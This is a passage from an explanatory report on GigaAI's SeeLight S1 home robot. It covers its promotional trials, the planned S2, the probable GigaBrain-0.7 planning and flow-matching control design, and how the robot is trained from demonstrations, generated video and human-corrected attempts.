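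The later news about the S1 is mostly promotional. On 24 June, Zhu and another co-founder, Sun Shaoyan, visited the headquarters of Red Star Macalline, a chain of furniture malls. The two companies agreed to develop home settings for robots, starting with a pilot in one mall, according to China.com's *红星美凯龙×国内首个世界模型“独角兽”极佳视界，共探具身智能家居生活解决方案* (2026). In another promotional text, which China.com published on 25 August, GigaAI said that the S1 had started working in real home settings at Guanggu Zhiyu. The text does not give the number of households or name any chores. It also describes a "recent" visit by the two co-founders to Red Star Macalline's headquarters, so it probably retells the June news, and its statement about Guanggu Zhiyu may also date from June.

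The mall robots would greet customers, guide them around and patrol the building. None of this is housework, although the malls' furnished showrooms, where nobody lives either, could give the robot more kitchens and living rooms to learn from. Other companies also prefer to start outside the family home. In *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, a People's Daily Overseas Edition article, Gong (龚, 2026) reports that Huang Qingqiu, co-founder of the robotics company 墨奇智能, sees the home as the end point for such robots but considers it more realistic to build up their abilities in hotels and apartments first.

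Gong's article, from November, covers home robots at an exhibition in Wuzhen and doesn't mention the S1, though GigaAI may not have exhibited there. According to the article, Figure, an American company, reported a success rate of about 56% for complete tasks in 30 homes that it had not used for training. This kind of result is missing for the Wuhan trial.

GigaAI may have delayed the family trial, or it may be running it without publicity. The company raises money partly on its plans for the home, so it has good reason to announce a clear success. Its silence is weak evidence that there hasn't been one, but it is not evidence that the robots failed.

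A trial of the planned size could produce much better evidence than Wu's visit. If 100 families each asked for one breakfast a day for 30 days, the robots would make 3,000 attempts. Independent attempts would give the average success rate to within about two percentage points, but attempts in the same kitchen tend to have similar results. In the extreme case, the robot would always succeed in some homes and always fail in others. The 3,000 attempts would then provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the margin would widen to about ten points. That is still far narrower than the range of 5% to 100% that is consistent with a single success.

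### What the plans for the S2 imply about the S1

Zhu expects the S2 to work better in compact bathrooms, so the bathroom in the promotional video was probably fairly roomy. The toilet cleaning shown there may not work in a small flat.

The planned 60% cut applies to the volume of the base, not its width. If the base shrank in proportion, each side would be about 26% shorter, because the cube root of 0.4 is about 0.74. If its height stayed the same, its length and width would each fall by about 37%. A base 60 centimetres wide, for example, would shrink to about 44 centimetres in the first case and 38 in the second. In a narrow kitchen, the change in width could determine whether a person can get past.

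The planned 40% extension of the S1's working range is meant to allow jobs at heights of up to 2.2 metres. If the 40% refers to height, the robot can now reach about 1.57 metres (2.2 ÷ 1.4), ten centimetres below the top of its head. That would be high enough to work at a counter and perhaps use the lowest shelf of a wall cupboard, but not to reach the upper shelves or the top of a window. The 40% may instead refer to the total space the arms can cover, in which case how high the S1 can reach now is unknown.

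A 70% longer battery life would mean 13.6 hours instead of eight, nearly a whole waking day. Eight hours of continuous work should be plenty for one household's chores, so the figure may include a lot of idle time, or GigaAI may want the S2 to stay active all day as a companion for children and older people.

These improvements are hard to combine. Wheeled robots usually carry their batteries in the base, where the weight helps keep them steady. If the battery took up the same share of a base with 40% of the volume, and the robot used as much power as before, each litre of battery would have to store 4.25 times as much energy (1.7 ÷ 0.4). Better battery cells alone are very unlikely to achieve that, so the engineers would have to reduce the robot's power use or find more room for the battery. A narrower base also makes a robot easier to tip over, particularly when its arms reach higher and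 further out. These problems could explain why the S2 has not appeared, but GigaAI has given no reason.

The S2's launch and the families' trial were due in the same quarter, so the S2's design can't have drawn much on the families' experience. According to Zhidongxi, GigaAI also planned to take bookings for a "founder's edition" of the S2 at that time, so the first customers would have had to decide whether to book before there was much evidence from homes like theirs.

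Shang told Wu that humanoid robots are also still too expensive for ordinary families, and expects household robots to reach them in three to five years. In the company's survey, people considered 50,000 to 100,000 yuan acceptable. GigaAI's target for June 2027 is a hardware cost just under 100,000 yuan, which leaves little room for servicing, repairs and profit. Humanoid Guide, citing Fast Company, gives an expected shop price of about $15,000 in June 2027. The date and amount match the cost target so closely that someone has probably mistaken the cost of making the robot for its price.

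## How a spoken request becomes a plan and then movement

GigaAI has described its robot-control software in detail, but the fullest description doesn't mention the SeeLight S1. Zhu told Shen and Du that the robot runs on a "self-developed embodied foundation model" (a large general-purpose model for controlling robots) but didn't name it. Yicai Global comes closest to naming the model, reporting that GigaAI used two of its models, GigaWorld and GigaBrain, to launch both the S1 and the Maker H01, but it gives no version numbers.

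### Which software the S1 may have run

By the time of Wu's visit, GigaAI had published at least three models that turn images and words into movement. *GigaBrain-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the GigaBrain series, and *GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) connected a later version to a world model. *GigaWorld-Policy* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) presented a "world-action model", in which one network learns to predict both future video and the robot's actions.

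Yicai Global calls GigaBrain a "world action model" too, although GigaAI's researchers call it a VLA. Yicai may have mixed up the two designs, or GigaAI may use the terms loosely in its publicity. Machine Heart's *How Data and Algorithms Enable Embodied Intelligence Scaling*, an account of the company's plans around the time of the launch, lists both designs as ways of producing actions, so it doesn't settle the question.

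*GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description, a design with three cooperating systems. It appeared in August 2026, more than two months after the breakfast, but the S1 may well have run an early version of the design in June. The paper's contributors include Zhu Zheng, Ye Yun, Sun Shaoyan and Dengke Shang, presumably the S1's project manager, and Machine Heart's earlier account divides GigaAI's algorithms into the same three layers. The paper is therefore the best available guide to how the S1 probably works, although the robot in Wuhan could have been running something older.

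Ye, Sun and colleagues tested the model on household tasks with two kinds of real robot: the AgileX PiPER, a pair of arms for tabletop work, and GigaAI's own Maker H01, which has a head, a waist and two arms. The H01's tasks included heating food and cleaning up dishes, much like the chores in Wuhan. Stuff noted that the H01 and the S1 look similar. According to Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries*, the first H01 went to the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, which helped to develop the S1.

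Yicai Global nevertheless treats the S1 and H01 as separate products. The S1 is also missing from the paper's list of 16 robot types that supplied training data, although Machine Heart says it supplied some. GigaAI may have listed the S1's recordings under the H01 because the two bodies are nearly identical, or the S1 may not have contributed any by August. The two robots are probably closely related, but no source confirms that they use the same arms, motors or cameras.

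GigaBrain-0.7 receives a code that identifies the robot it is controlling, and it has separate input and output layers for each type of robot. If the S1 has the same arms as the H01, GigaAI could transfer skills between the two robots with little extra work, but if the S1's arms are longer or bend differently, the same commands would put its gripper in the wrong place.

### The three systems

GigaBrain-0.7 divides the work between a planner (System 2), a predictor (System 3) and a movement generator (System 1). Information reaches System 1 last, despite its number. The numbering probably follows a robotics convention, borrowed from psychology, of using "System 1" for fast reactions and "System 2" for slower deliberation.

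| System | Input | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2: understanding and planning | Camera images and the request in words | A short description of the scene and the next subtask | 3 billion |
| System 3: prediction and evaluation | Camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the subtask | An image of the next goal and an estimate of progress | 5 billion |
| System 1: action and control | Camera images with a short memory, joint positions, System 2's text and signals from System 3 | A short run of movement | 3.5 billion |

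The public download, GigaAI's *GigaBrain 0.7 3.5B Base* (2026), has 3.5 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), too few to include System 3. The total matches one vision-language network of 3 billion parameters plus one "action expert" of 0.5 billion, which generates movement. Either Systems 1 and 2 share the vision-language network, or the download contains only System 1. Sharing seems more likely because GigaAI trained the two systems together.

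### From the request to a subtask

System 2 is a vision-language model, similar to a chatbot that accepts pictures. It first describes the relevant objects and their locations, then writes an instruction for the next subtask. In an example from the paper, the request is "hang the item on the hanger". System 2 writes that hats and bags are in view, then produces the subtask "pick up the red hat".

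The written description lets the model settle which object the request refers to before the arm moves. System 1 has much less to work out when it receives "the red hat" instead of "the item", which could be any of the hats or bags. If the robot picks up a bag instead of the hat, engineers can also use the text to check whether System 2 chose the wrong object or System 1 reached for the wrong place.

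System 2 can produce one subtask at a time, looking at new camera images before producing the next, rather than writing out the whole plan at the start. This would fit Zhu's claim that the S1 follows no script, and it makes the plan easy to change when something in the kitchen changes. However, the robot has to work out how much of the chore it has finished, and a single image, such as one of a closed microwave, often doesn't show this.

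GigaBrain-0.7 partly addresses this problem with a short visual memory. The software merges a few recent images into its representation of the current one, then discards the old images so that the model doesn't have to process several times as much data. Ye, Sun and colleagues compared otherwise matched versions of the model with and without this memory on a task in which similar-looking situations recur. The version without memory got stuck repeating the same action, while the version with memory broke out of the loop and continued. They show one representative run of each, so the comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often the memory solves it.

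The memory covers only a short stretch of recent images. It may be long enough to show that the robot has just let go of a door handle, but it would have to go back minutes to include the robot setting the microwave's timer.

### Goal images and progress

System 3 is a world model built on GigaWorld-1, one of GigaAI's video-prediction models. It takes the current view, the robot's joint positions and System 2's subtask, and generates a short video of the robot carrying out the subtask. The last frame becomes the *goal image*. For "open the microwave door", the goal image might show the door open with the gripper still on the handle.

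A goal image contains details that the words leave out, such as how far the door should open and where the gripper should end up. Wang and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument for GigaBrain-0.5M*, in which a predicted future lets a model aim for a particular outcome instead of having to average over everything that might happen next. This helps only if the prediction is right. If System 3 generates an image of the door swinging left when its hinge is on the right, System 1 gets a misleading target.

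Ye, Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about how far ahead the goal image is set. They match it to the subtask in one passage, to a single run of movement from System 1 in another, and to a point beyond that run in a third. If each run lasts a second or two, an image at the shortest of these horizons might show the gripper just reaching the microwave handle, while one at the longest might show the open door. They found that setting the image further ahead improved success on complex tasks, so they probably settled on the longer horizon.

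System 3 also estimates progress as a single number, *V*, which should rise as the robot gets closer to finishing the subtask. In GigaBrain-0.5M*, this number reflected the expected number of steps left, with a large penalty for failure. GigaBrain-0.7 instead uses mainly the camera images to estimate how much of the subtask the robot has completed.

In one of the paper's examples, the model's estimate falls sharply when a robot drops the lid of a box, and rises again once the robot recovers the lid. Detecting such setbacks could be very useful in a kitchen, but GigaBrain-0.7 makes only limited use of the estimate while the robot is working.

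### How System 1 generates a movement

System 1 produces movement in short runs, which researchers call *action chunks*. In Hugging Face's *GigaBrain-0.7 · 3.5B vision-language-action model*, a demonstration of the public version, the model takes three camera views, an instruction and the current joint angles, and produces a chunk of 50 steps for a pair of arms on a fixed base. Each step consists of 14 numbers. At 30 steps per second, the chunk covers about 1.7 seconds of movement.

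The S1 has a moving base, so its chunks may have a different length and contain more numbers. If they also lasted 1.7 seconds, eight minutes of continuous movement would take almost 290 chunks. Robots often carry out only the first part of a chunk before taking new images and generating another, which would raise the total.

The model generates each chunk by *flow matching*. It starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a sensible movement, much as an image generator turns random pixels into a picture. During training, the software takes a recorded movement and mixes it with random noise:

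x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The network then learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. Its training objective is to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = E[ ‖v(x, c, τ; θ) − (a − ε)‖² ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is a chunk of movement from a recording, covering a fixed number of steps from the current moment. In the demonstration it would be a list of 700 numbers.
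- ε is random noise, a list of the same length. The software draws each entry from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
- τ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the mixture. At 0, x is pure noise, and at 1 it is the recorded movement.
- x is the resulting mixture.
- c is the context, which includes the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. Later in training, it also includes the signals from System 3.
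- v is the network's prediction, and θ stands for the network's parameters.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all the entries in the list.
- E is the average over many recordings, draws of noise and values of τ.
- L is the resulting average error.

The target a − ε is the rate at which x changes as τ increases. Suppose the recorded movement is a single number, a turn of 10 degrees, and the noise is −2. Halfway between them, x is 4 and the correct prediction is 12. If the software starts with x at −2 and increases it at a rate of 12 while τ goes from 0 to 1, x reaches 10.

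When the robot is working, the software starts with fresh noise and has no recording to aim for. It uses the network to predict a direction, moves the numbers a small way in that direction, and repeats these two steps until τ reaches 1. The result is a new chunk that suits the current images and subtask.

Flow matching is more complicated than training a network to output the movement directly, but it works better when there is more than one good way to move. Suppose a mug stands between the gripper and the bread, and half of the training recordings go around it on the left and half on the right. A network that minimises its average squared error would learn the midpoint of the two routes and drive the gripper into the mug. With flow matching, the predicted direction also starts out as an average. But as the numbers drift towards the left-hand route, more and more of the recordings that resemble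 them go left, so the chunk settles on that side.

The action expert draws on the vision-language network at every layer, so it has access to the words and images throughout the calculation. The vision-language network doesn't receive the half-finished movement in return. The model can also express actions as a sequence of symbols, as a language model writes words, but GigaAI uses this method only for training. The robot's actual movements come from flow matching.

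### Requesting progress without comparing actions

System 1 also receives a simple yes-or-no signal about progress. During training, the software compares System 3's estimates at two moments within a chunk:

A = 1 if V(t + δ) − V(t) > 0, and otherwise A = 0

Here t is the earlier moment, δ is the time between the two moments, and V is estimated progress. A is 1 for a movement that brought the subtask closer to completion, and 0 for one that made no progress or set it back. System 1 learns from both kinds of movement, each labeled with its value of A.

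When the robot is working, the software supplies the label for progress in advance. This is like adding "high quality" to the prompt of an image generator that learned from pictures of mixed quality. Wang and colleagues, who used a similar signal in GigaBrain-0.5M*, explain with Bayes' rule why it should work. In a given situation s, the probability of choosing a movement a becomes:

P(a | s, progress) = P(a | s) × P(progress | a, s) ÷ P(progress | s)

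Suppose that half of the recordings of a microwave door show the robot pulling the handle along an arc, which makes progress 80% of the time, and half show it pulling straight back, which makes progress 20% of the time. The signal would raise the share of attempts in which the model pulls along the arc from 50% to 80% (0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5). The model would still pull straight back in the other 20%.

GigaBrain-0.7 requests progress, so it needs to generate only one chunk of movement at a time. This is much faster than generating several movements, scoring them and choosing the best, which would require the software to predict the result of every candidate before the arm moved. But scoring would let the robot reject a sweep of the arm that would knock over a glass. Nothing in the published design checks a particular movement before the robot makes it. System 3's goal image shows only what the subtask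 should lead to, so it doesn't check the movement System 1 generates.

System 1 can probably also work without System 3. In the later stage of training, the software left out the goal image half of the time and the progress signal 15% of the time, so that System 1 wouldn't depend on them too heavily. GigaBrain-0.5M* had a fast mode that skipped the world model and a standard mode that used it. A home robot could use the fast mode to move a gripper towards a bread packet and the slower standard mode to fit a dish into a microwave. GigaAI hasn't disclosed whether the S1 switches between modes like this.

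### What GigaBrain-0 did earlier

If the S1 ran an older model in June, such as GigaBrain-0, it may have reasoned differently. GigaBrain-0 has no separate System 3 and uses world models only to create training data. It judges space partly from depth images, which record the distance to each point in the picture. A depth image can help a robot tell whether a white plate is lying on a white counter or sticking out over the edge.

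Ye, Wang and colleagues added depth data to a vision network already trained on ordinary colour images. They set the new depth connections to zero at the start, so that the network kept its existing abilities and gradually learned to use depth. They also removed the depth data at random during training, so that the network could run on colour images alone. This is useful in a kitchen, where depth cameras often give poor readings for glass and shiny metal.

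GigaBrain-0 also produces three kinds of intermediate reasoning. The first is written subgoals, which in the training data follow standard patterns such as "pick [object]", "place [object] into [container]" and "open [device]". These patterns would cover most of the breakfast. The second is a path for the gripper, drawn as ten points on the camera image. For a microwave door, the points should follow the arc the handle makes as the door swings open. The third is a set of symbols that stand for actions, which the model outputs mainly to speed up training.

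The network learns all of this at once, using flow matching. Its training objective adds up the errors in the text and symbols, the movement and the ten-point path. The flow-matching part has the opposite sign from the one in GigaBrain-0.7 because the network predicts the direction from the movement to the noise. The software only has to follow the prediction backwards, from the noise to the movement.

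Later versions kept the written reasoning but relied less on the other aids. GigaBrain-0.5 made depth and the drawn path optional. GigaBrain-0.5M*, which is built on GigaBrain-0.5, added predictions of the future in a compressed form that people can't view directly. In GigaBrain-0.7, the prediction is an ordinary image, which engineers can inspect when the robot does something strange.

### Speech, driving and the computer on board

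None of the three systems takes sound as input. Before GigaBrain can act on a spoken request, other software has to detect the name "Xiaoguang", separate the speaker's voice from background noise and turn the speech into text. If that software transcribes "bread" as another word, the robot will go for the wrong thing even if the planner makes no mistakes. GigaAI hasn't disclosed which speech system the S1 uses.

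Separate software may also translate the request before System 2 receives it. Ye, Sun and colleagues used a language model to rewrite inconsistent instructions in their training data into a standard form, and matched some Chinese instructions to the English ones. If the S1's model learned mainly from short English commands, it would probably work best if other software first turned Wu's Chinese sentence into similar commands. That software could also split the request into "get the bread" and "heat the chicken wings". Some of the planning that Zhu attributes to the robot would then take place outside GigaBrain.

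Separate software probably also drives the robot between rooms. The S1 builds a three-dimensional map of the home, but no such map appears among GigaBrain-0.7's inputs. A conventional navigation program could use the map to drive the robot from the dining table to the counter, where GigaBrain would then control the arms.

GigaBrain may handle small movements of the robot's base near the counter, even if another program handles the trip across the room. GigaBrain-0.7's format for movement includes the speed of a robot's base, and GigaBrain-0 moved boxes and laundry baskets in tests that combined driving and lifting. A robot may also need to roll backwards while it pulls open a wide microwave door. The public demonstration doesn't show whether GigaBrain does this, because it uses arms on a fixed base.

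The S1's computer is also undisclosed. Ye, Sun and colleagues report that their chosen version of System 1 calculates a chunk in 0.22 seconds. That would be fast enough for smooth movement, but a robot's on-board computer may be slower than the one they used. In the tests of GigaBrain-0 on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, an outside model with 3.2 billion parameters took 1.28 seconds per calculation, while a version of GigaBrain-0 with 402 million parameters took 0.13 seconds.

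GigaBrain-0.7's System 1 is slightly larger than the slow model in that test, and System 3 is larger still. The S1 would therefore need a more powerful computer, a smaller or better-optimised model, or a connection to remote computers. A remote connection would send pictures of people's homes over a network, and the robot might stop working when the Wi-Fi failed.

GigaAI seems to be moving towards processing on the robot itself. Gasgoo's *D-Robotics and GiGAAI Enter Strategic Partnership* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed on 14 September to build a combined system in which GigaBrain runs on the device and GigaAI's world model evaluates strategies and helps with retraining after failures. The agreement came three months after Wu's visit, so it doesn't show where the S1's software ran in June.

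### An illustration with the bread and the wings

The table shows how the parts could work together on the request "Get me some bread, then heat the chicken wings in the microwave." It is based on the design of GigaBrain-0.7 and uses invented subtasks, so it is not a record of what the robot did in Wuhan. It leaves out the longer drives, which navigation software would probably handle.

| System 2's subtask | System 3's goal image | System 1's movement |
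|---|---|---|
| Pick up the bread | The gripper closed around the packet | Reach, close the gripper, lift |
| Put the bread on the table | The packet on the table, the gripper open | Lower the arm, let go |
| Open the microwave door | The door wide open | Grip the handle, pull it along an arc |
| Pick up the dish of wings | The dish level in the gripper | Grip the rim, lift |
| Put the dish in the microwave | The dish in the middle of the turntable | Move the arm in, let go, move it out |
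| Close the microwave door | The door shut | Push the door |
| Start the microwave | The display lit | Turn the dial or press the buttons |
| Take out the dish, after the wait | The dish outside, the gripper on its rim | Open the door, grip, pull back |
| Put the dish on the table | The dish beside the bread | Lower the arm, let go |

Each row would take several chunks of movement. After each chunk, the cameras would supply new images, and System 1 would continue with the same subtask until System 2 replaced it. The switch from bread to wings is a weak point because, when the robot returns to the counter, the table may be out of view and the short visual memory may no longer include the delivery. If the bread is gone from the counter, System 2 can infer that the robot has dealt with it. If a second packet is still there, the scene looks much as it did at the start, and the robot might fetch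 more bread. A simple written record of finished subtasks would prevent this, and the S1's software may well keep one.

If someone has left the microwave door open, System 2 should recognise this in the camera images, skip the subtask of opening it and go straight to picking up the dish. A robot with a fixed list of steps would reach for where the handle is when the door is closed, and grip nothing. Even if System 2 wrongly produced "open the microwave door", System 3's goal image would look almost the same as the current view, so System 1 would probably not move far. A half-open door is harder to handle because System 2 might treat it as open, and the dish could then hit the door's edge on the way in.

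Suppose the robot is moving chicken wings one at a time to a dish, and one slips out of the gripper onto the counter. If this happens at the start of a chunk and the robot completes the chunk, the empty gripper will keep moving towards the dish for another second and a half. The next images would show the wing on the counter, and the gripper's reported position would show that it had closed further than it could with food inside. System 2 could then repeat the subtask "pick up the chicken wing", and System 3 could generate a new goal image that starts from the wing's new position.

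System 3's progress estimate should fall when the wing drops, as it did with the box lid. However, the signal System 1 receives would remain set to "progress", so the fall wouldn't alert System 1 to the mistake. The robot would have to rely on the new images, the repeated subtask and whatever it had learned from recordings of similar mistakes to recover.

The robot also needs a rule against serving a wing that has fallen on the floor. A vision-language model may have learned this rule in its general training, but a planner that looks only for the missing wing could just as easily retrieve it and put it in the microwave. If the wing rolls under the robot's base, out of view of every camera, the robot may continue with one wing fewer, because the goal image for the next subtask would show a dish in the microwave, and a dish with five wings matches that image about as well as a dish with six.

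Waiting for the microwave is the hardest step to explain with this design. Ye, Sun and colleagues cut long motionless stretches out of their training recordings, so the model has few examples of a robot standing still for two minutes. The progress signal would also count waiting as no progress, because it is 1 only when estimated progress rises, and the view of a closed microwave hardly changes while the food heats.

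The countdown on the display could help, but the public version of the model shrinks each camera image to 224 by 224 pixels, so if the picture covers a metre of counter, a digit one centimetre high is only about two pixels tall. A camera on the robot's wrist could get closer. The simplest solution would be a timer outside GigaBrain that pauses the robot and then starts the next subtask. The S1 probably uses something like this.

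## How the robot is taught a chore

The two S1s in the model apartment learned their chores in less than a month of on-site training, according to Shen and Du. Wu doesn't mention a month, but reports more than a thousand training runs for each step of a chore. The Japanese version has several thousand, probably because of the translation, since the Chinese phrase (上千次) usually means a thousand or slightly more. None of the three reports explains what counts as a run.

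### A thousand runs in a month

If each of the robot's seven chores has ten steps, and each run of a step takes 25 seconds (about the robot's average pace during the breakfast), a thousand runs of every step would take about 490 hours. Two robots working eight hours a day for 30 days would total 480 hours, which leaves no time to put the dish back or crumple the shirt again between runs. Three thousand runs per step would need at least six robots on the same schedule. Both claims can be true, but only with longer shifts, extra robots or some training elsewhere.

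The S1 could plausibly have trained elsewhere, such as at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, which helped to develop it, though no source says that it trained there. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's First Humanoid Robot 7S Store in Hubei Province Generating Buzz* (2026) reports that the centre has 23 simulated scenes where more than 100 robots can train at once. The centre can collect over a million data entries a year. If one entry is one run of a step, it would need about 26 days to collect the 70,000 runs in the example above.

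GigaAI may also have counted something other than physical runs. For *GigaBrain-0*, Ye, Wang and colleagues used between 100 and 489 human demonstrations to teach each of six whole tasks, far fewer than a thousand per step. But the software reuses each recording many times. To teach a robot to prepare a roll of paper towels, it drew 128 examples at a time from 100 recordings, 20,000 times. That is about 25,600 examples per recording, far more than a thousand.

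### Recording and labelling demonstrations

Teaching a chore usually starts with a person guiding the robot through it. At the Hubei centre, Zhu Xiyong watched a trainer steer a robot as it sprayed disinfectant on café tables and wiped them down. Other trainers wore virtual-reality headsets and rehearsed folding quilts or putting things in a fridge. While the person guides the robot, the software records the camera images, the joint positions and how far the grippers are open. The network then learns to predict the recorded movement from the images and the instruction.

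A single recording of opening a microwave door shows one way to do it from one starting position. If the robot parks five centimetres further left, it needs a slightly different movement. Trainers therefore have to vary the starting position, the dish and the clutter on the counter, or the robot may learn a movement that works only from one spot.

Long recordings also need labels so the model can connect each stretch of movement with a subtask. For GigaBrain-0, software cut the recordings wherever a gripper opened or closed, and a vision-language model described each piece using a list of standard phrases. Cutting there works well for picking up a dish, but it could miss the robot pushing the microwave door shut, because the gripper may stay closed throughout. For GigaBrain-0.7, Ye, Sun and colleagues had a model divide the videos by what was happening in them, and people corrected the doubtful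 cases.

During training, GigaBrain-0.7 sometimes receives both the overall request and the current subtask, and sometimes only the request. In the second case, it has to write the subtask itself before it produces a movement. The same recordings therefore train it in both planning and movement.

The robot can learn bad habits from bad recordings, so GigaAI's software removes extreme joint readings, which it identifies separately for each type of robot. If the model keeps making unusually large errors on a recording, engineers check whether the label is wrong or the video is out of sync with the movement.

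### What the model learns before it reaches the apartment

A robot that had to learn everything from a few hundred demonstrations would probably not get far in a kitchen. GigaAI first trains its models on a large, mixed collection of data, a stage called *pretraining*. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks. The movement data for GigaBrain-0.7 came from five sources:

| Source | Hours | Share |
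|---|---|---|
| Real robots of 16 types | 20,536 | 55% |
| People using hand-held grippers with cameras | 8,252 | 22% |
| Video generated by world models | 4,153 | 11% |
| First-person video of people's hands | 2,862 | 8% |
| Physics simulation | 1,454 | 4% |
| Total | 37,257 | 100% |

The total equals more than four years of continuous movement. The Maker H01, which looks like the S1, supplied about 44% of the frames from real robots. Its recordings average about 1,050 frames, or roughly 37 seconds at the average frame rate for all the robots. Most are therefore much shorter than the breakfast in Wuhan, and probably show one subtask or a short task.

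Hand-held grippers are cheaper to use than robots, because a person can carry one around an ordinary kitchen and pick things up with it. But a human arm can reach positions that a robot's can't, so Ye, Sun and colleagues converted the movements people made with the grippers to fit the H01's arms, checked in simulation that the robot could carry them out, and replayed a sample on a real robot. First-person videos show an even wider range of objects and actions, but a two-fingered gripper can't reproduce some of the finger movements.

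The model also learned from about 272 million samples that combine images with text. Some are ordinary captions and questions about pictures. Others are questions about where one object is relative to another, or which part of an object a robot could grasp, press or pull. Questions like these can teach the model to find the handle on an unfamiliar microwave, but not how hard to pull it.

The training in the apartment was probably small by comparison. Reheating the wings takes twelve steps, and a thousand 25-second runs of each would take about 83 hours, or 0.2% of the hours in GigaBrain-0.7's movement data. If the S1 used a similar model, it arrived with some general ability to open doors and pick up dishes, and the month on site adapted that ability to one microwave and one set of dishes.

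### Making new examples with a world model

World models can create more training videos from existing recordings without more work by robots or trainers. In the method that Ye, Wang and colleagues call Real2Real transfer, software works out the distance to each surface and the outlines of the objects in a real video. A video generator then keeps that structure but changes the colours, materials and lighting according to a written prompt. Each clip yields about ten variants, so a recording made at a white counter can also teach the model about wooden and black ones.

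Another method shifts the picture to a new camera angle, fills in the areas the original camera couldn't see, and recalculates the robot's joint angles to match. GigaAI also makes simulated scenes look realistic and replaces human hands in first-person videos with robot arms. The most ambitious method generates a new video from one picture and an instruction. A separate network, called an *inverse dynamics model*, then estimates which robot movements would have produced that video.

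These methods teach the robot different things. A recoloured video contains the same movement as the original, so it can help a robot recognise a black microwave but can't teach it to press a button instead of pulling a handle. A new video could show the button being pressed, but the generator may get the physics wrong, for example by letting the door open before the gripper touches it. GigaAI's software scores generated videos for consistent geometry and plausible physics, and discards the worst. Some errors probably remain, particularly in things a camera can't see, such as the weight of a full dish.

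Generated video made up more than half of the pretraining data for GigaBrain-0.5. Wang and colleagues used over 6,000 hours of it and about 4,000 hours from real robots. In GigaBrain-0.7, the generated share fell to 11%, mainly because GigaAI had about five times as much real robot data. GigaAI seems to have used generated video partly to make up for recordings it didn't yet have.

### Learning to move without forgetting words

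Movement training can damage a model's ability to understand language. When the action expert generates the wrong movement, the training software adjusts the parameters that contributed to the error. Without protection, these include the parameters that the vision-language network uses to distinguish a fork from a spoon or "left of the plate" from "right of the plate".

Training on robot recordings does little to preserve most of that knowledge. If every recording in a kitchen shows the same white dish, the model can reduce its errors by always reaching for the white dish and ignoring the instruction. It would then perform well in training but fail when somebody asked for a blue dish.

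Earlier GigaBrain models used *knowledge insulation*, which stops the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language network. The network still learns something about movement because it is also trained to output actions as symbols. But it can't adapt how it represents the scene to suit precise control, which requires details such as exactly where the edge of a plate is.

GigaBrain-0.7 uses *soft knowledge insulation*, which reduces these changes without blocking them completely. For each parameter in the vision-language network, the training signal is:

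g = g₁ + αg₂, with 0 < α < 1

Here g₁ is the change that would reduce errors in text and symbols, g₂ is the change that would reduce errors in continuous movement, and α sets how much of g₂ gets through. The insulation would be complete when α is 0 and absent when α is 1.

Suppose the text errors alone would raise a parameter by 2 units and the movement errors alone would lower it by 10. Without insulation, the parameter falls by 8, and the model gets worse at language. If α is 0.1, the movement errors lower the parameter by only 1, so it rises by 1 overall. The action expert's own parameters still receive the full signal from the movement errors, so it can learn at normal speed.

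Ye, Sun and colleagues say only that α lies between 0 and 1, and their experiments don't compare soft insulation with complete insulation. The image and text samples also help protect the model's language ability during pretraining, so it is hard to tell how much of that protection comes from the insulation.

The risk may be greater in post-training, the stage most like the month in the apartment. GigaBrain-0.7's training objective at this stage includes only errors in movement, so it doesn't correct the network's errors in text. A robot that had practised the same breakfast thousands of times could get very good at heating wings but worse at following a request to serve them cold. Mixing other requests and some image and text samples into the training would reduce this risk. GigaAI hasn't disclosed whether it did this for the S1.

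### RAMP: learning from attempts and corrections

People who guide a robot well rarely make serious mistakes, so their recorded demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from one. When the robot works alone, a small error can put its gripper in a position that no trainer recorded. The robot's next movement is then likely to be worse, and the errors can build up until it misses the handle it is reaching for.

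GigaBrain-0.5M* addresses this with RAMP, a method in which the robot also learns from its own attempts. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, or learning from the results of actions. RAMP has four stages.

**Training the world model.** The world model first learns from about 4,000 hours of real robot recordings. It learns to predict images at four future points, up to 48 steps ahead. It also learns to predict a *value*, an estimate of progress that subtracts one point for each remaining step and many more for failure. If the robot is certain to succeed in 100 more steps, the value is about −100. Adding a 10% chance of a failure with a 5,000-point penalty lowers the value to about −600.

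**Training the robot's controller.** The software next uses these values to judge each stretch of movement in the recordings. It calculates an *advantage*, which shows whether the movement went better or worse than expected. Leaving out a small discount for later steps, the formula is:

advantage = points during the stretch + value at the end − value at the start

Suppose the value is −300 when the robot takes hold of the microwave handle. The robot then pulls for 50 steps, and the value rises to −230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the movement saved about 20 steps. If the value had risen only to −270, the advantage would have been −20. The software gives the movement a yes-or-no label based on whether the advantage exceeds a set threshold. It then trains GigaBrain-0.5 to produce movements that match the label and the predicted future. It hides the world model's signals 20% of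 the time so the robot can also work without them.

The robot then attempts the task on its own while a person stands by. If it jams the dish against the side of the microwave, the person takes over, backs the dish out and puts it in correctly. The recording then includes a mistake this robot actually makes and a way to recover from it. Switching control from the robot to the person can cause a jerk or a pause, so the software finds and removes these moments to keep the robot from learning them.

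The person's help makes it harder to judge the attempt as a whole, since the wings may reach the table only because somebody freed a jammed dish. Judging each stretch separately helps, because the value should fall when the dish jams and rise when the person frees it. The robot can then learn from the person's correction without treating the jam as good performance.

Finally, the software retrains both the controller and the world model on the new attempts and older data. If it retrained only the controller, the calculated advantages could shrink towards zero, leaving no clear signal of which movements were better. The improved robot then makes more attempts, and the cycle repeats. As the robot stops making simple mistakes, people can spend their time correcting the harder ones.

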